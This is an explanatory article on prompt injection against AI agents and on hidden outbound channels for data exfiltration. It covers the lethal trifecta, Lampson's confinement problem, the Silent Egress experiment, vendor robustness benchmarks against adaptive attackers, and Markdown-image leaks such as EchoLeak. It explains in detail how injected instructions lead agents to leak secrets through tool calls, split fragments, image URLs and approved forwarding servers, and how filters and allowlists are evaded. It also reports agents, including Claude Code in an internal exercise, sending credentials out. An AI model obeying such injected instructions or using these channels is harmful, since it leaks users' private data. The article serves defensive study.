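# Prompt injection and hidden outbound channels: why sandboxing a model's output does not stop all data leaks

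## What are prompt injection, sandboxes and outbound channels?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) coined the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside showed that a translation program using GPT-3 would abandon its task if the sentence it received contained an order to do something else. The harm in those early cases was mostly an embarrassing reply. It grew once developers turned models into agents by connecting them to tools such as mailboxes and web browsers, so that a model's output can cause actions. An agent can pass private data to a stranger, which security engineers call exfiltration, while the answer on the user's screen looks normal. Here, "hidden channel" means any path, other than the answer the user sees, by which data leaves a system. Such a path is hidden only from the user,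 and may be an ordinary web request of the kind the system is built to make.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small but complete example of a data leak caused by prompt injection. Alice asks her agent, which has a tool for fetching web pages, to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number and reads the email, which an attacker sent. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address on the attacker's server that includes the account number. If the model follows the instruction, the request itself delivers the number to the attacker, even if no page exists at that address, and Alice still gets her summary.

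### The agent loop and the context window

A language model by itself only produces text. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts the model, acts on its output (for instance by calling a function with inputs the model chose) and puts the result into the next prompt.

In an ordinary agent, Alice's request might take four passes through the loop. On the first, the model proposes a tool call, a structured request to look up the account, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the number. On the second, the model proposes to read the email. The software retrieves it, and the whole text, including the attacker's instruction, enters the context window, which is all the text the model works from at that moment. On the third pass the model should write the summary, but it may instead propose a fetch, which the software executes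 as it did the other two calls. On the fourth pass the model writes the summary, which is the only output Alice reads.

By the third pass, the context window holds the developer's instructions, Alice's request, her account number and a stranger's email in one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The same network layers process all the tokens, so models have no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) puts it.

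Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database can never treat data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for prompts, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same fix. A model only predicts the next token, and that mechanism does not distinguish instructions from data, even when the model is trained to favour instructions.

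Such training helps a good deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Filters on incoming text usually miss the most effective real attacks, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which compares these attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible requests. It says that recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie without the context. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

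### Direct and indirect injection

The attack on Alice is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to her agent puts instructions in something it will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to human visitors. An agent may also read content the user did not choose, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, call it implicit injection when instructions arrive this way.

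NIST defines direct injection as a prompt injection by the system's main user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection more narrowly, as cases where someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model.

One incident does not fit neatly into either category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as a direct injection because the text came through the user. Its model-level defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped it.

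### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says this kind of theft is possible only when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Alice's agent has all three. Without access to the account number, the injected fetch would have nothing valuable to send. If the agent read no mail from strangers, it would not receive the injected instruction. Without the fetch tool or another outbound channel, the model could follow the email's instructions completely and still not leak the number.

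In Dongol's example of that last case, a monitor between the model and its tools withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still attempt the call, but the monitor refuses it and the attacker observes nothing. Alice still gets her summary, because summarising an email doesn't require a fetch. If the task also required sending a reply after reading the email, the same treatment would take away the tool for sending it.

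The task often determines which of the three has to stay. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* give the example of an agent that reviews code from an unknown contributor. That agent has to read untrusted content, so the remaining options are to hide the secrets or cut off network access. Willison considers the outbound route generally the easiest to remove. Vendors seem to agree. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, and vendors usually fixed it by closing the outbound route, which left the model as vulnerable to injection as before. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed in 2026, also limits outbound requests, and OpenAI warns in its documentation that an injection could still distort an answer.

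Removing one of the trifecta's three properties prevents data theft but little else. An injected instruction can delete files without sending anything out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline built on the trifecta, therefore widens the third property to cover changing state as well as communicating externally. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session.

Recognising external communication is the harder problem in practice. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients. For example, a GitHub connector could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

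### The confused deputy

Alice's agent did only what it had permission to do. In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The operating system let the compiler write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

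Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

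Alice's agent gets its authority to read the account number and fetch pages from Alice. The email's author has no authority to do either. Lan and colleagues say this differs from the classic confused deputy because the uncertainty is less about whom the agent serves than about what that person intended, since the model cannot reliably separate Alice's request from instructions in the content it retrieves. David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what it can do while confused. The blog post cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose content it processes. Under that rule, an agent could not use Alice's account number in a web request after reading a stranger's email.

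### Three things called sandboxing

Strictly speaking, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code running inside it can reach. People also use "sandboxing" loosely for three different safeguards, and the attack on Alice gets past two of them without breaking them.

An output check inspects the model's answer for secrets or harmful content before the user sees it. In Alice's case, the answer is an accurate summary of an email. The account number leaked one step earlier, in a tool call, which a check on the final answer does not examine. Lan and colleagues found that most of the successful leaks in their experiments escaped output checks for this reason.

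Isolating the code an agent runs limits which files and programs that code can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system enforces it on the tool that runs commands and on any program those commands start. By default, commands can read files outside the working directory but can't change them. Alice's agent, however, ran no code. The number was already in the context window, and the fetch tool may well run outside the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, Anthropic runs local tool servers outside the virtual machine that confines the agent's code, partly because some of those tools have to interact with other programs on the computer.

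Limiting network access is the safeguard that applies directly to Alice's problem. Egress controls decide which traffic may leave a system, usually with an allowlist of approved destinations. A request to the attacker's server fails if the server is not on the list and the fetch tool's traffic passes through the control. However, the allowlist does not check what a request to an approved destination contains or which account will receive it. Anthropic learned of a case in which injected instructions made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, which were an approved destination. Anthropic summarized the incident by saying that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company has since added a check that the request carries the session's own credentials.

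Code isolation and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access can send out any sensitive files it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of letting a program use data without passing it on is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential input. Access controls can keep the service from reading the customer's other data, but they don't stop it from sending the input to the service's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that leaks are also harder to detect than poor work, because they generally leave no evidence such as wrong outputs. Alice is in the customer's position,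 since she can't tell from a correct summary whether her data leaked.

Lampson sorted the escape routes into three categories.

- **Storage channels** use something that the operating system keeps and another program can read, at once or later. A temporary file will do. So will the mere fact that a file is open, if another program can test for it.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service produces as part of its job. His example is the bill, which the service's owner must receive and whose figures can encode a few bits of the customer's data.
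- **Covert channels** are "not intended for information transfer at all". A service can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program watches the machine's performance. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets the data through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

In these terms, Alice's account number left through a legitimate channel. A fetch tool is meant to request pages, and the address, like the bill, could carry extra information. If the agent had instead written the number into a shared document for the attacker to open later, that would have been a storage channel.

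Lampson dismissed the surest remedy, forbidding the confined program to call any other program, as impractical. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer computes the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or decline the job. A comparable rule for an agent would have Alice, or a fixed program acting for her, write every outgoing address, so that the model had nothing to vary. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce the masking by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson's alternative is to limit the channel's capacity and tolerate some leakage. In 1975, Steven Lipner judged that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert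 channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to a passage quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007).

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies the confinement problem to agents. Some controls check a message's destination, and others search its content for recognisable secrets. Data disguised inside an ordinary-looking message to an approved destination can pass both. The paper calls this a covert channel, but Lampson would have called it a legitimate channel, because the program is supposed to send the message. Later writers have also changed his terms, and now commonly count storage channels as covert.

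### Covert channels and side channels

In a covert channel, something inside the system, such as a planted program or an agent following injected instructions, sends data out through a mechanism not meant for communication. In a side channel, an observer infers information from the timing, traffic size or other traces of the system's normal operation, without anything inside sending it. For example, if an injected instruction makes an agent signal Alice's account number by varying the timing of its requests, the agent is using a covert channel. If the agent is working as it should and an eavesdropper guesses the subject of Alice's email from the size of the encrypted traffic, the leak is through a side channel.

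The same mechanism can serve for both deliberate signalling and unintended leaks. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. An attacker usually plants a program inside the system to do the signalling, but a malicious user can exploit some of these channels directly, without one. A model that never obeyed an injected instruction would send nothing through a covert channel on an attacker's behalf, but the sizes and timings of its traffic would be unchanged and could still leak information. Noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets, would rule out both kinds of leak if what the observer sees is defined to include timing and size.

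Security reports on agents seldom follow this usage. Greshake and colleagues write of attackers extracting users' data "via side channels", and Lan and colleagues write of "tool-mediated side channels". But the leaks that Lan and colleagues measured were web requests that an agent made by following injected instructions. Those requests had a sender and used a tool built for communication, so they were legitimate channels in Lampson's sense.

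## How often does an injected instruction make an agent leak data while its answer looks harmless?

In about five of every six runs of the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the injected instruction made the agent leak data while its answer looked harmless. The agent used a small model, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Leading commercial models resist most known attacks, but their failure rates range from below 1% to above 90%, depending on how skilled and persistent the attacker is.

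### The Silent Egress experiment

The researchers, who work at eBay, ran an agent on their own computers with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from Alibaba. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent automatically fetched a preview of the page and put the text in its context window, where the researchers had also placed a made-up secret. One server supplied the malicious pages. A second server, standing in for the attacker's, logged the requests it received, so the researchers could count leaks without relying on what the model wrote.

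The attack varied in three ways. The instruction could sit in the page's title, its body, the text of a link, or the metadata description, which visitors don't normally see. The agent could reach the page directly or through a chain of up to three redirects. The instruction could be to send the whole secret in one request or four fragments in separate requests. That makes 16 configurations, with 30 runs of each.

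A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those successful attacks, the secret left only through the network and the visible answer stayed benign. About 84% of all runs therefore leaked the secret while giving a harmless-looking answer. A check on the answer alone would have caught about 5% of the successful attacks.

The 88.1% figure measures requests, not leaked secrets. The difference is small in the 240 runs where the instruction asked for the whole secret at once. A request arrived in 238 of those runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of them. The instruction's position also hardly mattered in these runs. Instructions in the title, body and link text produced a request every time, and those in the metadata did so in 96.7% of runs. Redirects made almost no difference.

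The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server, which confirms that the injected instructions caused the requests. The paper also treats outbound traffic as a signal with no false positives, but the control runs can't establish that, because a harmless page gave the agent no reason to contact that particular server. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's address in advance and has to pick out the bad request from all the legitimate ones an agent makes, which the experiment did not test.

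### Splitting the secret into fragments

Some companies use data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing traffic for recognisable secrets. Lan and colleagues asked whether an agent could get past such a check by sending the secret in pieces, which they call sharded exfiltration.

Their main measure for this question is Leak@k, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in any of the first *k* outbound requests. Leak@1 was 0.967 when the agent sent the whole secret at once and 0.263 when it split the secret, a drop of 73%.

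The paper also gives a Leak@3 of 0.158 for split secrets, which its own definition does not allow. Any run with sensitive data in the first request also has sensitive data in the first three, so

Leak@1 ≤ Leak@2 ≤ Leak@3.

At least one of the two figures is wrong, or the researchers calculated them in a way the paper does not describe. The Leak@1 figure matches the average of the paper's results for the individual configurations, so the Leak@3 figure is more doubtful.

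Even the Leak@1 figure is hard to interpret. Leak@1 counts a run as a leak if any fragment of the secret appears. A request reached the attacker in 185 of the 240 runs with split secrets, or 77%. If each of those first requests carried a fragment, as the attack intended, Leak@1 should have been close to 0.77. The measurement may have recognised only larger pieces of the secret. In that case, the 73% drop would mean that the secret became harder to recognise, and it would be a poor measure of how much data escaped.

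The paper defines a fourth measure, the completion rate, as the share of runs in which all the fragments arrive, but it does not report a value. The attacker received some data in 77% of these runs, but readers can't tell how often it was enough to reconstruct the secret.

Splitting the data across several requests made the attack less reliable, reducing its success rate by between 17% and 37% depending on where the instruction was placed. The paper suggests that the longer instruction competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra tool call gave the model another chance to make a mistake. A more capable model might manage the extra steps better. Despite the problems with the numbers, the concern about filters remains, because a filter that examines one request at a time has little to recognise in a fragment of a few characters.

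### What stopped the leaks, and why the comparison is generous

To compare defences, the researchers chose a configuration in which the undefended agent had leaked every time, with the instruction in the page's body and the whole secret sent in one request. They tested each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
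| System prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

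The hardened system prompt and the delimiter tags work only if the model follows them. The tags alone had no effect. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced the number of runs that leaked data from 20 to 17, a difference small enough to be chance.

With the allowlist in place, the model obeyed the attacker in all 30 runs, but no request got out. Software checked the destination after the model had written the request, so the model's mistake didn't matter. This is good evidence for putting the check outside the model, but weaker evidence about how well allowlists work in practice, because the attacker's domain was plainly off the list and blocking it was almost automatic. According to the paper, an attacker could instead go through a compromised site or a redirect on an approved domain.

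The filter for suspicious addresses had an even easier test. It blocks any address containing one of several words, including "collect", and the test server's address contained that word. The filter's perfect score may reflect the researchers' choice of name more than its ability to recognise an attacker.

The two content filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet the attempt rate fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking values. The paper suggests that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, and that it avoided random-looking values while the second filter was active. But a reformatted secret should have passed the keyword filter and been counted as a leak, and in the set-up as described, the model isn't told that a filter is running. Both results should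 be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The experiment as a whole also favoured the attacker, as the authors say. They put the secret directly in the context window, so the agent never had to find it. The system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and the agent received the page as raw text with nothing removed. They tested only one model and only web requests, not DNS or timing channels. However, they used simple injected instructions with no serious attempt at persuasion, which worked against the attacker.

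Lan and colleagues did not test commercial models, citing terms of service and legal risk. They argue that these models could be more vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions and uses tools more reliably might also carry out an attacker's instructions more reliably. That worry was reasonable, but it does not account for the training that developers now give their models to resist injection.

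### Current models against known attacks

Anthropic published its test results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's *System Card* (2026) when it released the model in September. The figures are unusually useful because they separate known attacks from attacks optimised for the test. Anthropic released the model's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The test of known attacks uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models and spread them over 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving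 money. The figures therefore cover more than data leaks, and they do not measure how often the agent's final answer looked harmless.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. On known attacks, some current models are far more resistant than the small model in the Silent Egress experiment, but others still fail often when the attacker can make several attempts.

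The comparison between companies is not quite even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection and the others through their public services, which may include such protections. Anthropic also left out models that people had attacked in the competitions, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but every rate in it therefore comes from attacks written for other models.

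Failure rates also varied widely by type of task. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed 4.1% of the time when operating a computer through the screen, 0.3% when coding, and 0% when calling tools directly.

Anthropic's later models appear to have kept or extended these gains. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

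TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an injection arrives directly in the chat and higher rates when it arrives through tools and outside content. An attacker would use the second route against Alice, whose agent reads email from strangers, so a low failure rate in chat is a poor measure of her risk.

### Attackers who adapt

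A benchmark of known attacks can underestimate how often real attacks succeed, because developers can train against similar attacks and a real attacker can study the finished product and write a new one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, which mainly used attacks that existed before the defence did. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated optimisation and human testers. They broke all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most.

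Anthropic cites this work and warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning, with some human guidance. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, but against earlier Claude models, and then runs it unchanged against the new ones. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

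Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once. All the models used extended reasoning. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
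|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Opus 5 looked robust against the earlier attacker but was almost defenceless against the stronger one, even though the model and the 40 scenarios were the same. Anyone who saw only the 2.68% result from the earlier attacker would have trusted the model far too much.

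The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters when the attacker gets one try. They help much less against an attacker who can make 200 attempts, who succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes and 38 without them.

Another safeguard caused most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger Shade test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all of the successful attacks came from its responses. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the injection in none of them. This result is encouraging, but Fable 5.1 only answered requests that the filter had not blocked, so they may not be typical. The distinction also matters little to users, since the product includes the older model. Anthropic says it is working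 on how its filters interact.

These results give mixed support to Lan and colleagues' argument that more capable models are more vulnerable. Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, resisted the stronger Shade attacker much better. But the fallback complicates the comparison, because Opus 5 passed some of its requests to an older model and Sonnet 5 did not. Extended reasoning had no consistent effect. Against the stronger Shade attacker, it lowered Sonnet 5's failure rate from 40.30% to 19.47% but slightly raised Opus 5's.

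Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test, not a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. Both points are fair, but an attacker can subscribe to a widely sold agent and practise on that copy without alerting the eventual victim, so the 200 attempts are less artificial than they seem.

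The best results come from a test of browser agents. Professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic applied them to newer models in 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in 29 attempts (2.64%) across 10 scenarios. It never failed with "auto mode", which combines the probes, which check what enters the model, with a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. But the testers wrote these attacks for an older model, so the result does not show how auto mode would fare against attacks tuned to beat it.

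*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's own adaptive tests. SecurityWeek describes one attack that generates candidate injections, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones, without using any knowledge of the model's inner workings. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from known attacks, so it does not show that the success rate of adaptive attacks has since fallen to that level.

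Developers have also begun to use adaptive attackers to improve their models. In late 2025, OpenAI found a new class of injections against its browser agent during internal testing, then retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show further progress or remaining weaknesses.

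This approach finds and fixes weaknesses before customers encounter them. The two versions of Shade show that it is limited by the quality of the attacker, so a model that looks safe against its developer's best attacker can still fail against a stronger one.

### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

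1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, in the test that gave Fable 5.1 its best adaptive result, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through the screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, so *p* is about 0.07%. The formula then gives a 13% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Across 14 scenarios, that predicts just under two breaches, and Anthropic found two. With 1,000 attempts at a single scenario, the chance would rise to 51%.

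However, attempts are not always independent. In a similar screen-based test without safeguards, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to February 2026 figures given by VentureBeat. If attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of succeeding by the tenth and near certainty long before the 200th. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

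The likely reason is that this attacker succeeds quickly in some scenarios and cannot succeed in others. If so, the simple formula overstates the risk to any one well-defended task. This is less reassuring for a company with many agents doing different jobs, because an attacker can look for the agents that are easy to exploit.

Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern, as the Shade attacker was far more successful in coding than in screen-based tasks. Any report of a model's injection rate should therefore include the task, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

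Attempts can also accumulate across victims. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular target. An attacker who doesn't care which agent is compromised can tolerate a very low success rate. At a failure rate of 0.07%, a million such emails would compromise about 700 agents. The actual number could be higher or lower, because agents built on the same model will tend to resist or obey the same email together.

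### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these leaks work in real products, and Willison lists more than a dozen such demonstrations. *The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, describes three vulnerabilities in Google's Gemini assistant. One let a user's saved information and location leak through Gemini's browsing tool. The other two let an attacker inject instructions through the user's search personalisation and through the logs that Gemini's cloud assistant reads. All three have since been fixed.

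Unlike a benchmark, a demonstration of this kind shows that the route existed in a product people were using, but not that a criminal ever found it. Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code is also a demonstration, because the attacker was a colleague.

There is less evidence of criminal activity. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This is a sign of intent and investment, but it does not establish how many agents have leaked data to criminals or how often the tools work against products with current safeguards.

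The small number of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that few have occurred, because victims may not notice them. In the Silent Egress experiment, the agent's answer gave the user no reason for suspicion in 95% of the successful attacks. The researchers could count these attacks only because they controlled the server that received the data. A victim would have to find the request in its own network or tool logs, where it could look like any other page request from the agent.

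## How do images and links in a model's answer send data out, and can filtering the answer stop it?

In the Silent Egress experiment, most of the leaks bypassed the visible answer. The answer itself can also leak data, because displaying it may make the user's browser contact other servers. A filter is more likely to stop this kind of leak, since the stolen data is in the model's text. Filters stop many such leaks, and vendors have fixed most of the failures that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. But the same kinds of failure keep recurring, mostly through approved servers that forward or store whatever they receive.

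### From an image address to a leak

Even if Alice's agent had no tool for fetching web pages, the attacker's email could tell the model to put an image in its summary. Many chat interfaces accept answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures, and convert them into HTML, the language of web pages. Both formats specify an image by its address, and the browser requests the picture from the server at that address as soon as it displays the answer. If the model has written Alice's account number into an address on the attacker's server, the request sends the number there.

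Alice sees the picture but not its address, so the leak is hidden from her even though the number is part of the answer. The picture can also be almost invisible. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a security company's report on an email program and related products, describes one that was a single grey pixel.

A link can contain the same data, but Alice would normally have to click it. Microsoft (2025) makes this distinction when describing its own defences, listing images, links and tool calls as separate ways to leak data. In programs that preview links, no click is needed. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a title and thumbnail for any link in a message, and according to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, this sends the same type of request as a click. OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through such apps, was vulnerable to this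 leak in its default Telegram configuration, though users can turn the previews off.

Willison's collection of posts on data exfiltration from chatbots had reached 41 by late 2025. He names the Markdown image as one common form of exfiltration.

### What the two standard defences assume

The first defence is to sanitise the answer by removing or disabling its risky parts before the user sees it. A sanitiser might delete links to outside websites, or mark an image's code as plain text so that the browser shows the code instead of requesting the image. This works if the sanitiser recognises everything the display software will treat as a link or image, and finishes before the browser requests any of it.

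The second is a content security policy, a rule that a website gives the browser about which servers its pages may load content from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the draft standard, describes it as a way to control what a page can fetch or execute. For images, the policy lists approved domains and the browser refuses all others. This works however the model wrote the address, so the policy can block an image that the sanitiser missed. However, it does not stop a leak if a request to an approved domain can deliver data to an attacker, and it applies only to the pages that carry it.

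Microsoft calls defences of this kind deterministic, because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Training a model to resist injection, or using a classifier to detect it, is probabilistic and only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, and the failure rates of models under adaptive attack support that preference. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct, and an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can use it every time.

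Microsoft added a deterministic block after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images. The company says that when it receives a report, it fixes the reported flaw and looks for variants. Two later leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, suggest that finding the variants is difficult.

### A link format that the filter missed

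When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant material and puts what it finds in the context window. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from that context by sending the employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack as needing no click. The employee only had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email.

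Microsoft's classifier for keeping injections away from the model missed this email because the instructions seemed addressed to the employee and the text never mentioned an AI. The next safeguard was a sanitiser that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It caught links and images in the usual Markdown format but missed those in an alternative format that the display software also accepted.

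This was an ordinary bug, and a vendor can fix it by adding the missing format to the sanitiser, but someone may later find another format that it misses. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an analysis of the public reports, recommend restricting answers to a safe subset of Markdown and removing everything else. The sanitiser would then remove an overlooked format instead of letting it leak data, though the missing content would be a nuisance for the user.

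Even with the image in the answer, the attack would have failed because the browser blocked requests to the attacker's server, which was not on the list of approved image sources. The researchers needed an approved server that would pass the data on.

### Approved domains that forward, expire or store

They found two, both belonging to Microsoft. SharePoint, which hosts company websites and files, had a service that fetched outside addresses on a visitor's behalf, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program, did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then contacted the attacker. A content security policy governs only the browser's requests, so it could not block the server's request. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery.

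Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips links in the alternative format and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

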